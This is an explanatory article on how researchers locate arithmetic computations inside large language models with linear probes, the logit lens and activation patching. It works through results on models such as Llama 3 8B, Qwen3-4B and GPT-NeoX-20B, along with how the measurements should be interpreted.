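# Locating arithmetic inside a large language model with layer-by-layer probes and activation patching

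## Layers, positions and intermediate values

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts what comes next. Many of these models can answer short arithmetic problems without writing out any steps. Given "17 + 25 =", for example, they produce "42". Researchers who try to locate arithmetic inside a model want to know after how many layers the network has computed that number, and over which part of the prompt. Their work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which explains what a network does by examining its internal computations. They rely mostly on linear probes and activation patching. Linear probes are simple classifiers or regressions trained to predict a chosen number from the network's internal state. Activation patching means copying an internal state from one run of the model into another and measuring how the output changes.

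Interest in locating arithmetic inside a model comes partly from AI safety. Developers can monitor a model by reading the reasoning it writes before an answer, but this works only to the extent that the model needs to write its reasoning down. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, therefore try to bound how much computation a model can do between one written token and the next. Arithmetic is convenient for studying this unwritten computation because the experimenter knows every intermediate value that should appear. Researchers also want to know whether models calculate at all. Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, list three ways a model might get a sum right: a strategy that generalises, a set of superficial heuristics, or memorised training examples. A correct answer alone is not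 enough to tell which one the model used.

### Tokens, positions and the residual stream

A program called a tokenizer first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words, pieces of words, numbers or punctuation marks. The answer to the problem "(17 + 25) - 9 =" is 33, and the obvious way to compute it produces an intermediate value, 42. If we ignore spaces, which tokenizers handle differently, a model with whole tokens for small numbers receives this problem as eight tokens: the opening bracket, 17, the plus sign, 25, the closing bracket, the minus sign, 9 and the equals sign. A token's position is its place in the prompt.

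The model keeps a vector at every position, often several thousand numbers long, called the residual stream. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a July 2026 paper from Anthropic, describes it as a shared memory that every layer reads from and writes to. At the first layer, the vector encodes little more than the token at that position. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by a fixed matrix to score every token in its vocabulary, and the scores at the equals sign determine the answer.

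In between, each layer makes an addition. Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023), in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, write the update at position $t$ and layer $l$ as

$$h_t^{(l)} = h_t^{(l-1)} + a_t^{(l)} + m_t^{(l)}$$

where $h$ is the residual stream, $a$ is the output of the layer's attention block and $m$ is the output of its MLP block (short for multilayer perceptron). The formula leaves out a rescaling step, layer normalisation, that does not change the general picture. If we unroll the formula, the state at any layer is the original token vector plus everything the blocks have written so far, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, point out. So a number written at layer 12 stays in the stream unless some later layer cancels it.

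Attention moves information between positions. Each attention block contains several heads that work in parallel. At each position, a head computes a query vector, a key vector and a value vector from the state there. It takes the dot product of that position's query with the keys at the same position and every earlier one, divides each result by the square root of the head's dimension, and applies the softmax function to get positive weights that sum to one. The head then sums the value vectors using those weights, applies a linear map, and adds the result to the residual stream. For example, a head at the equals sign that puts nearly all its weight on the token 9 brings information about the 9 to the position where the model has to produce the answer.

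An MLP block works on one position at a time. It computes

$$W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$$

with the same matrices $W_1$ and $W_2$ at every position. The nonlinear function $\sigma$ acts on a vector that is typically much longer than $h$ itself, and the entries of that longer vector are the neurons. The MLP at the equals sign has no access to the 25 unless attention has already carried something about it there. Hence the usual shorthand, that attention moves and MLPs transform. It is a rule of thumb (a weighted sum of value vectors is itself a small calculation), but a good one to start from.

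The layer at which an MLP can first use an operand depends on how the model orders attention and the MLP. In a standard transformer, the MLP reads the state after attention in the same layer has updated it. In GPT-J, the six-billion-parameter model in the main experiments of Stolfo and colleagues, attention and the MLP both read the state from the previous layer, so an operand that attention brings in at layer 13 first reaches an MLP at layer 14.

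A location in the model consists of a layer and a position, so a 32-layer model has 256 locations on the eight-token prompt above.

### How numbers become tokens

Tokenizers also split numbers in different ways. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (Dutulescu, Ruseti and Dascalu, 2026) reports that PaLM, the early Llama models and the Qwen models give each digit its own token, while newer Llama versions and the latest open GPT models have a separate token for every number of one, two or three digits. *Tokenization counts* (Singh and Strouse, 2024) reports that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also use tokens of up to three digits. Older vocabularies cover these numbers less completely. A table in *Convergent Evolution* (2026) lists 819 single-token numbers between 0 and 999 for GPT-2.

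Longer numbers are harder for models with three-digit tokens. *IGC* (2025) describes how Llama 3.1 8B groups digits in threes from the left, so that 123456 becomes 123 and 456, but 1234567 becomes 123, 456 and 7. The token 456 stands for 456 in the first number and 4,560 in the second, and the model has to infer which from the number's length. Singh and Strouse found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did better at arithmetic when the digits were grouped from the right.

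A researcher who wants one position per operand and one prediction for the answer has to use numbers that fit in a single token. Stolfo and colleagues kept operands and results between 1 and 300 for this reason, and their results may not hold for seven-digit sums. The tokenizer also changes how much of the answer the model has to produce in one run through its layers. Llama 3 8B has to produce "33" as a single token. Gemma 2 9B splits numbers into digits, so its first run only has to produce the first "3", and it can then run again with that digit in its input to produce the second. The first run may still have to take the units into account, since a carry can change the tens digit.

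### Where the 42 could be

Attention in these models reaches only backwards, so the state at 17 cannot reflect the 25 that follows it. The earliest position that could hold 42 is the token 25. At that point the prompt could still continue with "× 3", and only the closing bracket rules that out. The model could compute 42 at either position, or do all the arithmetic at the equals sign, where attention can fetch all three operands. Wherever the addition happens, 33 must be in the state at the equals sign by the last layer, because the model makes its prediction from there.

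The model might also reach the answer without computing 42. It could take 17 - 9 = 8 and then add 25, in which case the intermediate value is 8, which cannot exist at any position before the token 9. Or it could work by columns, with 7 + 5 - 9 = 3 in the units and 1 + 2 = 3 in the tens, which gives 33 without a carry or a 42.

Two findings make the column route more plausible. On single additions and subtractions of three-digit numbers, Baeumel and colleagues found largely separate groups of neurons for the hundreds, tens and units of the result, even in models that hold the whole number in one token. They also cite work on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku that describes one pathway for the rough size of a sum and another for its last digit. Neither finding is about two-step problems, but both show that models can reach a sum by a method few people would write down.

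An experimenter who looks for a particular intermediate value is guessing at the model's method. If a probe for 42 fails, the model may still have calculated 33 in another way. If the same problem was in its training data, the model might also have recalled 33 without any intermediate value.

### What depth allows

In a forward pass, the model runs each layer once, in a fixed order. If 42 first takes shape at layer 18, only layers 19 and up can subtract 9 from it, even if the first 18 layers contain machinery for subtraction. Steps that depend on earlier results must therefore fit into the layers in the right order. He, Fan and colleagues (2026) state the general limit in *Ceiling of a Task*. They note that each state draws only on the layer below, so in a model with $L$ layers information travels at most $L$ steps in one pass. A longer prompt adds positions but not layers, so it doesn't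 raise this limit.

In practice, this limit is not very tight for two small sums. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated upper bounds on the longest chain of elementary operations, such as additions or multiplications, in one pass of Google's Gemma 3 models at the maximum prompt length. The bounds were 4,490 for the smallest of the four models they analysed and 11,662 for the largest. Much of that depth comes from adding up long vectors, so the bounds do not count reasoning steps, but they do not rule out an addition followed by a subtraction.

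A transformer can do more than one reasoning step per layer, because it can process several positions at the same time and one vector can hold information from several tokens. *Limit Analysis for Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning Tasks with Information Propagation Rules* (2025) therefore estimates that the maximum number of reasoning steps an $L$-layer transformer could do in one pass is between $2^{L-1}-1$ and $(3^{L-1}-1)/2$, provided its vectors are long enough. For three layers that means three or four steps, and a trained three-layer model did reach the predicted maximum. For 32 layers the lower figure is above two billion, but this is a theoretical limit and doesn't describe what a real model has learned.

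Impossibility theorems are just as far from practice. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) builds on a 2024 proof that an $L$-layer model must fail to compose $L$ functions in sequence whenever $Hdp \le n^{2^{-4L}}$, where $H$ is the number of heads, $d$ their dimension, $p$ the numerical precision in bits and $n$ the length of the input. Even with two layers, the condition requires $n$ to be at least $(Hdp)^{256}$, which is far longer than any prompt. The paper hypothesizes that the same bottleneck matters at ordinary lengths.

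He and colleagues trained small transformers, most of them with four layers, to multiply out a sequence of elements from a finite group, which can be done by updating a running product at each element. Without written steps, the models did well on short sequences, but their accuracy fell sharply as the sequences grew. Models with more layers stayed accurate on longer sequences.

A model can get around the limit by writing out intermediate steps. A chain of thought is the text that a model writes before its answer, for instance "17 + 25 = 42, and 42 - 9 = 33". Once the model has written "42", that token becomes part of the input to a new forward pass, and every layer can work on it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that this is the only way information from a late layer can reach an early one in a transformer. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024)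 shows formally that with $T$ written steps, a transformer of constant depth can solve any problem that a Boolean circuit of size $T$ can solve. In the group task, the models that wrote out running products solved every length tested, up to 128 elements, but their accuracy fell to chance when the experimenters erased what the models had written.

A direct answer has no such help. If the model computes 42 before reaching 33, it must do so within its layers, and 42 should become readable at an earlier layer than 33. Anthropic's researchers saw this kind of pattern in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They told the model to evaluate 3² - 2 silently while copying out an unrelated sentence about a painting. They then applied a refined version of the logit lens, a technique that translates a layer's state into the vocabulary tokens it favours, at a token in the middle of that sentence. The readout showed "nine"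 at intermediate layers and "seven" at later ones. In the last few layers it switched to the next piece of the sentence, and the arithmetic did not appear in the text.

### Decodable, computed, used

Concluding that Sonnet 4.5 squared 3, got 9 and subtracted 2 involves three claims about the 9: it is decodable, meaning someone can read it from the model's state; the model computed it; and later layers use it, meaning the answer depends on its being there. Each claim can be true without the others.

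A probe can decode the intermediate value 42 from a model that never computed it. If the state at the equals sign holds 17 and 25 as separate quantities that a linear readout can pick up, a linear probe trained to predict the sum can add them itself. The model may also have formed 42 at the closing bracket but then reached 33 column by column. In that case, the 42 is what Barez and colleagues call "leftover" information, present in the state but without effect on the output. If the model recalled 42, the value could be decodable and used even though the model calculated nothing. A poor probe result does not show that a value is missing, since the model may hold it in a form that a linear probe cannot pick up.

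Linear probes and the logit lens give evidence about whether a value can be decoded from the model's internal state, while activation patching gives evidence about whether the model uses it. For example, if we copy in the state from a run on "(17 + 26) - 9 =" and the answer changes from 33 to 34, that state carried something the answer depends on. No single method shows that the model computed the value. Evidence for that has to come from controls on the probe, tracing the neurons involved and checks on the training data.

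Patching one location may leave the answer unchanged even though the model normally relies on what is there, because the model can hold the same information in several places. A large effect is easier to interpret, but Barez and colleagues warn that even a part of the model whose replacement changes the answer a great deal may contribute only a little to the computation. The patched state that changes the answer from 33 to 34 might contain the sum 43, or it might contain only the 26, which is added several layers later.

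## Reading values out of each layer with probes and the logit lens

Most attempts to locate arithmetic start with decoding, because it narrows down which values a model might hold and in which layers. Suppose we want to know whether a model forms the 42 in "(17 + 25) - 9 =". One problem is not enough, because a linear probe has to learn from examples. The usual procedure is this:

1. Choose a value to look for and work out what it is for every problem. If the value is the sum of the first two numbers, the label for the problem above is 42.
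2. Run the model on many problems of the same form, without changing its weights, and save the residual stream at every layer and position.
3. For each location, train a separate classifier to predict the label from the saved vectors.
4. Measure how often each classifier is right on problems that were not in its training set.
5. Plot that accuracy by layer, with one curve for each position, and compare it with guessing.

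The standard choice is a softmax classifier. If there are $K$ possible labels, the probe has a weight vector $w_k$ and a bias $b_k$ for each of them, and it gives label $k$ the probability

$$p_k = \frac{\exp(w_k \cdot h_t^{(l)} + b_k)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \exp(w_j \cdot h_t^{(l)} + b_j)}$$

where $h_t^{(l)}$ is the residual stream, as before. The probe predicts the label with the highest probability. Training adjusts the weights to minimise the cross-entropy, which is the average of $-\log p_y$ over the training problems, with $y$ the correct label for each one. Since the probe can only compare weighted sums of the numbers in the state, it has little room to do arithmetic of its own. A more powerful classifier would have more.

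Step 4 is essential because high accuracy on the training set doesn't show that a state encodes the value. Each state in Llama 3 8B has 4,096 numbers, and a linear classifier with that many inputs can fit 800 training problems perfectly even with shuffled labels.

Many researchers save activations only at the last position, where the model produces its answer. On the eight-token prompt above, that cuts the number of classifiers for a 32-layer model from 256 to 32, but the researchers can't tell whether the model had already computed the 42 at the closing bracket.

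The onset layer also depends on the accuracy threshold the researcher chooses. Yan (2025), in *Addition in Four Movements*, counts a value as clearly represented only when the probe's accuracy is at or near 100%. A threshold of 50% would put some of these onsets several layers earlier.

### The logit lens

The logit lens skips the training. It takes the matrix $W_U$ that turns the last layer's state into a score for every token, and applies it to an earlier layer:

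$$\text{scores}^{(l)} = W_U\, h_t^{(l)}$$

The logit lens applies the model's output layer to the activations at layer $l$, which gives the prediction the model would make if layer $l$ were its last. Implementations usually apply the model's final normalisation first. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced the technique in 2020. It works like a linear probe that has one label per token and uses the output layer's weights. Because it isn't trained on labelled examples, it can't learn to add the operands itself, as a trained probe might.

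The logit lens can miss a value that a trained probe would find. The lens scores token $u$ above token $v$ when $(w_u - w_v) \cdot h$ is positive, where $w_u$ and $w_v$ here are the two tokens' rows in $W_U$. Qwen3-4B, for example, writes numbers one digit at a time, and each of its states has 2,560 dimensions. The differences between the rows for its ten digit tokens span at most nine dimensions. If the model stores a 7 in a direction at right angles to those nine, the scores of all ten digits shift by the same amount, and the lens gives no sign of the 7. A trained probe can use any of the 2,560 dimensions, so it can learn that direction. A later layer of the model can also read the 7 from that direction and write it back in a form that raises the score of the token "7".

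The lens has other weaknesses. Researchers often check whether the right number is the top token in the whole vocabulary, but a word or a line break may outrank it. Some values also have no token of their own, so a "1" at the top of the list could be a carry or the first digit of the answer. The Jacobian lens, discussed later with multi-step problems, is a refinement meant to read intermediate layers better.

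### Onset layers in Llama 3 8B

Yan applied both methods to the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3 8B, which got 99.7% of three-digit additions right. The prompts had the form "Calculate: 123+456 = ", and the probes read the state at the final space, just before the answer. Yan trained one probe for each of the 32 layers on 80% of the problems, tested it on the rest and averaged five runs. For sums up to 999, the answer is a single token.

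| What becomes readable | Method | Layers |
|---|---|---|
| The form of the problem | Probe | Near 100% by layer 14 on four-digit numbers |
| Carries in each column | Probe | Accuracy climbs from layer 14 and is near 100% by layer 19 |
| The exact sum | Probe | Sharp rise around layer 16, near 100% from layer 19 |
| Each digit of the sum | Probe | Gradual rise in the middle layers, high and stable after layer 28 |
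| The sum as the top token | Logit lens | First at layers 23 to 31, most often layer 30 |

Yan interprets this as four stages, in which the model represents the formula's structure, then the core of the computation, then the result as digits, and finally the output. The measurements support some parts of this account better than others.

The form of a problem includes the relative size of its operands as well as its layout. Yan's probe had to distinguish problems with the larger number first, problems with the smaller number first and problems that add a number to itself, so the state must have held some information about which operand was larger. The probe was trained on two-digit numbers and still worked on four-digit ones, so this information has a similar form for numbers of different lengths.

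The carries do not clearly come before the sum. Accuracy for the sum starts to creep up at layer 8, and both are near 100% at layer 19. In a written column addition a carry has to come first, but these curves don't show that order. (A later section, on neurons, describes a different probe that can read the answer in Llama 3 8B from about layer 16.)

It is also odd that the digits of the sum become readable about nine layers after the sum itself. Yan's sum probes had to separate ten neighbouring results, such as 500 to 509, which differ only in their last digit, so their success at layer 19 means that the last digit is already readable there, at least within a narrow range. However, the sum probes had 400 problems for each result, while the digit probes had 1,000 problems spread over all three-digit results. The digit probes' smaller and more varied dataset may explain at least part of the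 delay.

In the sum experiment, a test problem such as 123 + 377 will often have its mirror image, 377 + 123, in the training set, which makes the test easier. Only 501 ordered pairs of non-negative whole numbers add up to 500, so 400 problems use up most of them. This overlap probably doesn't explain the high accuracy, because larger sums have more possible pairs, yet the curves for 900 to 909 look much like those for 500 to 509.

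A value can also become harder to read in later layers. Accuracy for the carry in the hundreds column peaks around layer 19 or 20, then drops noticeably and recovers a little. Yan suggests that once the carry is less necessary, later layers may add information that partly obscures it.

Yan also tested whether the model represents results in the same way for other operations, by applying a probe for the hundreds digit of sums to subtraction and multiplication. The paper's reported accuracies conflict. The results section gives a peak above 80% for multiplication and between 60% and 70% for subtraction, while the discussion puts both near 90%, with subtraction slightly ahead. Both sets of figures are far above the 10% expected from guessing, so the model represents results in partly the same way across the operations, but the paper doesn't settle whether subtraction or multiplication is closer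 to addition.

Yan argues that the four stages favour computation over memorisation, but in the list of limitations calls the evidence correlational and says that future interventions, such as activation patching, would have to show whether the model uses the features or follows a carrying procedure. The order in which the stages begin doesn't rule out recall, since a recalled sum would also become readable at some layer. Yan found a broadly similar order in Mistral 7B, at somewhat different layers.

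### Six layers between the probe and the lens

Yan ran the probe and the lens on different sets of problems. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, compared them directly on Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers. The main task was to add three ten-digit numbers, and the dataset contained 10,000 problems. The model writes its answer from left to right, with one forward pass per digit. Wen and colleagues stopped each run at the first mistake, so for every state they analysed, all the earlier digits of the answer were correct.

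Up to layer 23, neither linear probes nor the logit lens predicted the next digit much better than chance. The probes' accuracy exceeded 80% from layer 24 and soon passed 90%. The lens's accuracy stayed low until layer 30 and then climbed to the same level, so someone using only the lens would have located the digit about six layers too late. The gap appeared for both the correct digit and the digit the model wrote, and again with four numbers instead of three.

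Wen and colleagues call layers 24 to 29 the phase of latent computation, in which they claim the model has computed the digit but not yet translated it into a token. The comparison is good evidence that the model has not yet translated the digit in these layers, but weaker evidence of where it computed the digit.

In a second experiment, Wen and colleagues trained small neural networks as probes at every layer. Accuracy jumped at layer 24 for three values at once: the correct digit, the model's own digit, and the last digit of the column sum before any carry. When they probed the attention and MLP outputs separately, information about the incoming carry rose in sharp steps in the attention outputs and mostly later in the MLP outputs. The jump at layer 24 could therefore mark the point where attention brings the column's digits to the position where the model needs them. The probe might then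 add three digits itself, even if the model has not yet added them. The linear probes are less open to this objection, but it still applies to them.

Two-dimensional maps of the states also change at this layer. From layers 1 to 23, the states form ten large clusters, one for each possible value of the digit the model has just written. At layer 24 these clusters merge into a single elongated shape, which later separates into curves that correspond to different column sums. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they have not traced the circuit that does the arithmetic.

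### Decoding after attention and after the MLP

The logit lens can also be applied within a layer. In *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026) applied it twice per layer, first after the attention output was added to the residual stream and again after the MLP output was added. They compared two older models, GPT-NeoX-20B and GPT-2 XL, on prompts such as "Please calculate 306 + 136 =". They kept all operands and results at or below 520 because both models have a single token for every number up to 520. GPT-NeoX-20B solved 97% of additions with numbers up to 99 and 79% of the larger ones, while GPT-2 XL solved 8% of the smaller additions and none of the larger ones.

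In GPT-NeoX-20B, number tokens received between 87% and 99% of the probability after attention at layers 9, 12, 14 and 21. The first operand was the top token after attention in at least one layer for 49% of the problems, and the second operand was for 45%. Neither operand ever appeared among the top predictions after an MLP.

On the larger problems, the correct result rose towards the top of the decoded tokens between layers 35 and 40, and its probability jumped again in layer 44, the last one. The model seems to have represented the result's approximate size earlier, since the numbers decoded after attention moved much closer to the result at layer 28. On the smaller problems, the result emerged as early as layer 26 and was the top token by about layers 32 to 34. This model therefore doesn't add at a single layer, even for two-number problems with the same wording.

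Baeumel and colleagues conclude that attention brings in the operands and the MLPs assemble the result, which agrees with earlier patching work by Stolfo and colleagues. They found no such division of labour in GPT-2 XL, where the readings after attention and after the MLP looked alike and operands appeared in both. They suggest that the division is crucial for doing arithmetic well. But the two models differ in size and training data as well as in skill, so comparing them cannot show which difference matters.

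Baeumel and colleagues also found that in 64% of the problems, when one operand reached the top of the lens's list, the other never did. They infer that the model treats addition somewhat like applying a function, with one operand as the explicit argument and the other held in some implicit form. That may be right, but the lens would give the same result if the second operand were present in directions that the output layer ignores.

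In one example from their own data, information about the operator had evidently reached the last position more than twenty layers before the lens displayed it. The plus sign first became the top token after attention at layer 37, but replacing the attention output at layer 14 with the one from a matching subtraction problem lowered the probability of the correct sum by more than 30%.

Baeumel and colleagues also tried problems with three operands, such as "75 + 16 - 48", but GPT-NeoX-20B got at most 12% of them right. In 62% of the problems, no more than one operand ever became the top token. The researchers consider this a likely reason for the failures, though the logit lens could be failing to show operands here too.

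### Whole numbers or digits

The choice of label can decide whether a probe succeeds. One obvious label is the number itself. A linear regression probe predicts it as

$$\hat{x} = w \cdot h + b$$

which works if larger numbers lie further along one direction in the state. Fangwei Zhu, Damai Dai and Zhifang Sui argue in *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* that models do encode numbers this way. Levy and Geva (2025), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, point out that the predictions of such probes correlated strongly with the true numbers but were rarely exact. A probe that reads 371 for 375 does well on a correlation and fails as a basis for arithmetic.

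Levy and Geva suspected that models store a number as separate digits instead of as a single quantity, partly because of the mistakes models make. They gave Llama 3 8B 5,000 problems with seven numbers to add, and most of its wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100. When problems had four to eight numbers, about 80% of the errors affected a single digit, often not the last one. If the model stored the total as one noisy quantity, its errors should cluster just above and below the right answer.

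To test this, they used a circular probe. It places the ten digits at equal distances around a circle, so that digit $x_i$ corresponds to the point

$$\text{circle}(x_i) = \left[\cos\frac{2\pi x_i}{10},\ \sin\frac{2\pi x_i}{10}\right]$$

The probe is a matrix $P$ with two rows, which maps the state to a point in the plane. Training minimises the squared distance $\lVert Ph - \text{circle}(x_i)\rVert^2$. The predicted digit is $10\theta/2\pi$ rounded to the nearest digit, where $\theta$ is the angle of the point $Ph$. For example, a 7 sits at 252 degrees. The circle makes 9 and 0 neighbours, rather than placing them at opposite ends as a line would.

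Levy and Geva trained a separate probe for each digit place. They fed the models bare numbers up to 2,000, trained the probes on 1,800 of them and tested on the other 200. From layer 3 onwards, the probes recovered every digit of a number in 91% of cases for Llama 3 8B and 92% for Mistral 7B. When they repeated the experiment with digits in other bases, base 5 reached 67% for Llama and 72% for Mistral, and none of the rest got above 16%. A probe that placed the whole number on a single circle was exactly right in less than 1% of cases.

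The success is more surprising in Llama 3 8B than in Mistral 7B, which reads numbers one digit at a time. Llama has a single token for 375, and nothing in that token shows that the digits are 3, 7 and 5. The model must have learned the digits of its number tokens from how those tokens are used in text.

These results are compatible with a linear code for a number's size. A circle with 2,000 points leaves less than a fifth of a degree between neighbours, so slight noise gives the wrong number. The test shows that a single circle is too imprecise for exact arithmetic, but the state may still contain information about size. Levy and Geva say that a model may hold several representations of a number at once.

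They also checked whether the model uses the digit code. In prompts of the form "375 + 0 =", they moved one digit to the opposite side of its circle at layer 3. Moving the tens digit, for example, should turn 375 into 325. The model gave exactly the intended number in 10% to 15% of cases, depending on the digit place, and came close in about half. A comparable edit based on the linear code was exact less than 1% of the time. The digit code evidently affects the output, although most edits didn't produce the exact number intended.

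The findings above concern numbers that the model was given. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, looked at results instead. They trained probes on Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, to read the hundreds digit of a three-digit sum at the equals sign. Linear regression did poorly at every layer, but a softmax classifier and a circular probe, using the same states and labels, both reached about 92% accuracy in the last four or five layers.

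Linear regression works only if the digits lie in order along one line, but in the deeper layers of Gemma 2 2B they form something closer to a circle. A softmax classifier can read either arrangement because it gives each digit its own direction. Someone who had tried only regression would have concluded that those layers didn't contain the answer.

### Probes that predict a wrong answer

Sun and colleagues tested whether probes could detect from a model's states that it was about to make a mistake. They selected 800 addition problems so that Gemma 2 2B got about half of them wrong, and trained separate probes for the hundreds digit the model would write and for the correct one. Both probes did well in the late layers, and the one for the correct digit was over 90% accurate. A probe that only tracked the model's output would have been right about the correct digit about half the time. The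 probe could in principle have done the addition itself, but a control at an early layer, discussed later with copied inputs, makes that less likely.

The simplest error detector compares these two probes and flags a mistake when they disagree. Others are single classifiers trained to predict whether the answer will be right. Most of the detectors were over 90% accurate in the late layers and some came close to 95%, compared with 50% for guessing. The test set had only about 240 problems, so differences of two or three points between detectors mean little.

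Sun and colleagues then applied the same probes to GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, without retraining them. They kept the problems that need only addition and asked the model to write each step as an equation. The probes were right about 85% of the time at the equals signs in these equations. The model therefore encodes numbers in a similar way within a longer chain of thought. The test is easier than it may sound, though, because the model had already turned the story into an addition problem before the probes read anything, and the text just before the equals sign looked much like the training prompts.

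The detectors were less useful for fixing mistakes. One flagged 200 steps, of which 178 were wrong. Sun and colleagues told the model that the flagged step looked suspicious and asked it to redo the step. With the most effective messages, the model corrected 11.8% of the wrong steps and left all the correct ones unchanged. When Wen and colleagues tried a similar method on long sums with Qwen3-4B, it corrected almost nothing, and overall per-digit accuracy fell from 86.3% to 79.9%.

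Wen and colleagues offer an explanation of how a state can contain both a wrong digit and the material for the right one. They propose that the model represents the incoming carry as a continuous quantity, which they call the carry potential:

$$\Phi_p = \sum_{j \ge 1} \frac{r_{p+j}}{10^j}$$

Here $r_{p+j}$ is the sum of the digits in the column $j$ places to the right of column $p$. Rounding $\Phi_p$ down to a whole number gives the true carry. A small error in the model's estimate of $\Phi_p$ can change the carry only when the true value is close to a whole number.

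One of their examples is 651,507,672,825 + 369,229,089,834 + 294,552,136,401. In the millions column, the digits 7, 9 and 2 add up to 18. The parts of the numbers to the right of that column add up to 899,060, so the carry potential is about 0.9. Because this is less than 1, nothing carries and the digit should be 8. The model wrote 9, as if the carry potential had been 1.

If the noise in the estimate follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, the chance of a wrong carry is

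$$Q\!\left(\frac{\delta}{\sigma}\right) + Q\!\left(\frac{1-\delta}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\delta$ is the fractional part of $\Phi_p$ and $Q(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds $z$. Wen and colleagues fitted $\sigma \approx 0.05$ for Qwen3-4B. The formula then gives an error rate of about 2% when the potential is 0.9, 50% when it is exactly 1 and practically zero at 1.5. The measured errors follow this pattern fairly well ($R^2 = 0.80$), with peaks near whole numbers. With five numbers to add instead of three, the fitted noise rises to 0.25. In a sample of 705 wrong digits, 657 were off by exactly one.

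The account also fits the probe results at the last layer. Linear probes at the fifth digit of the answer were 98.6% accurate for the last digit of the column sum and 96.8% for the carry, but only 82.4% for whether the model's digit was correct. If errors are borderline cases of rounding, there should be no clear marker of error to find. When Wen and colleagues pushed last-layer states from one carry value towards the next, the output digit changed, and borderline cases needed smaller pushes. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the last layer feeds directly into the output, so moving a state from the region for 4 to the region for 5 should produce a 5.

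Probes can also help correct the model's answers. One probe estimates the column sum and another the carry potential, and the method replaces the model's digit if it fits neither the estimated carry nor a nearby one. This raised accuracy per digit from 86.3% to 89.6%, and the share of completely correct sums from 28.1% to 32.4%. In a separate test, replacing the probe's estimate with the true value raised accuracy per digit to 96.0% for the carry but only to 90.5% for the column sum, so most of the errors evidently come from the carry.

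The same experiments only partly support the claim that the model holds the right answer when it writes a wrong one. Wen and colleagues trained a probe to predict the correct digit and used its predictions to override the model's output, but this fixed only 31.7% of the wrong digits. Sun and colleagues had trained their probe on a dataset in which half the answers were wrong, so it had many more training examples where the correct digit differed from the model's.

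## Activation patching on a single operation

A probe can read a value that the rest of the model ignores. Activation patching tests for this by altering the model's state in the middle of a run and measuring what happens to the answer. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe a general procedure, which looks like this for arithmetic:

1. Choose a source prompt and a target prompt that have the same number of tokens but different answers, such as "25 + 7 =" (32) and "14 + 9 =" (23).
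2. Run the model on the source prompt and save its internal states.
3. Run the model on the target prompt, but replace the state at one location with the saved state from the same location. The later layers then run as usual.
4. Measure how far the output has moved from 23 towards 32, compared with an ordinary run on the target prompt.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for every layer and position, and average the results over many pairs of prompts.

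This produces a map with one number per location. With a four-token prompt and a 28-layer model, each pair of prompts takes 112 patched runs.

The saved state can be the whole residual stream at a position or only the output of one attention or MLP block. Replacing the stream after layer 20 swaps everything the first 20 layers have put there, while replacing the output of the MLP at layer 20 swaps only what that MLP adds. Patching the stream shows whether the information that decides the answer has reached a position by a certain layer, and patching a block shows whether that block helped supply it. Heimersheim and Nanda advise starting with the stream before moving to smaller parts.

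### Measuring the shift

Stolfo and colleagues measured the shift with a quantity they call the indirect effect:

$$\text{IE}(z) = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{rise for } r}{P(r)} + \frac{\text{fall for } r'}{P^*(r')}\right)$$

Here $z$ is the patched state, and $r$ and $r'$ are the answers to the source and target prompts. $P$ and $P^*$ are the model's probabilities in an ordinary run on the target prompt and in the patched run. The rise and the fall are the changes in each answer's probability from the ordinary run to the patched one. Suppose a patch raises the probability of 32 ($r$) from 0.02 to 0.30 and lowers the probability of 23 ($r'$) from 0.60 to 0.25. The first fraction is 0.28/0.02 = 14 and the second is 0.35/0.25 = 1.4, so the effect is (14 + 1.4)/2 = 7.7.

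Because the first fraction divides by the source answer's starting probability, a tiny starting value can make the fraction very large. If the starting probability of 32 had been 0.0002 and everything else had stayed the same, the effect would have been about 750. In an average over many pairs, that one pair would count as much as almost a hundred pairs like the original.

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, repeated part of the experiment on GPT-J and found that the first fraction usually outweighed the second, because the model gave the source answer very little probability before the patch. Dividing by that small probability magnified the differences between layers, so the map showed an extremely sharp peak.

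Zhang and Nanda recommend the logit difference instead. A logit is a token's score before the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The logit difference between 32 and 23 equals $\ln P(32) - \ln P(23)$, because softmax exponentiates each logit and divides the results by the same total. In the example, the patch raises this difference from $\ln(0.02/0.60) = -3.4$ to $\ln(0.30/0.25) = 0.2$, a change of 3.6. The table compares the measures on this patch and three others.

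| Source answer | Target answer | Change in source probability | Indirect effect | Change in logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 to 0.30 | 0.60 to 0.25 | 0.28 | 7.7 | 3.6 |
| 0.0002 to 0.30 | 0.60 to 0.25 | 0.30 | 750 | 8.2 |
| 0.0002 to 0.003 | stays at 0.60 | 0.003 | 7.0 | 2.7 |
| stays at 0.02 | 0.60 to 0.25 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.9 |

In the third row, the patch makes almost no visible difference to the output, yet its indirect effect is nearly as large as in the first. The patch also has some effect on the logit difference. Heimersheim and Nanda consider this sensitivity an advantage of the logit difference, because each component adds its output to the residual stream and the logits are a nearly linear function of that stream. The same increase of 2 in a logit may raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where the probability started. The log-probability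 of the right answer has a similar problem, because it can hardly rise once the model already gives that answer a high probability.

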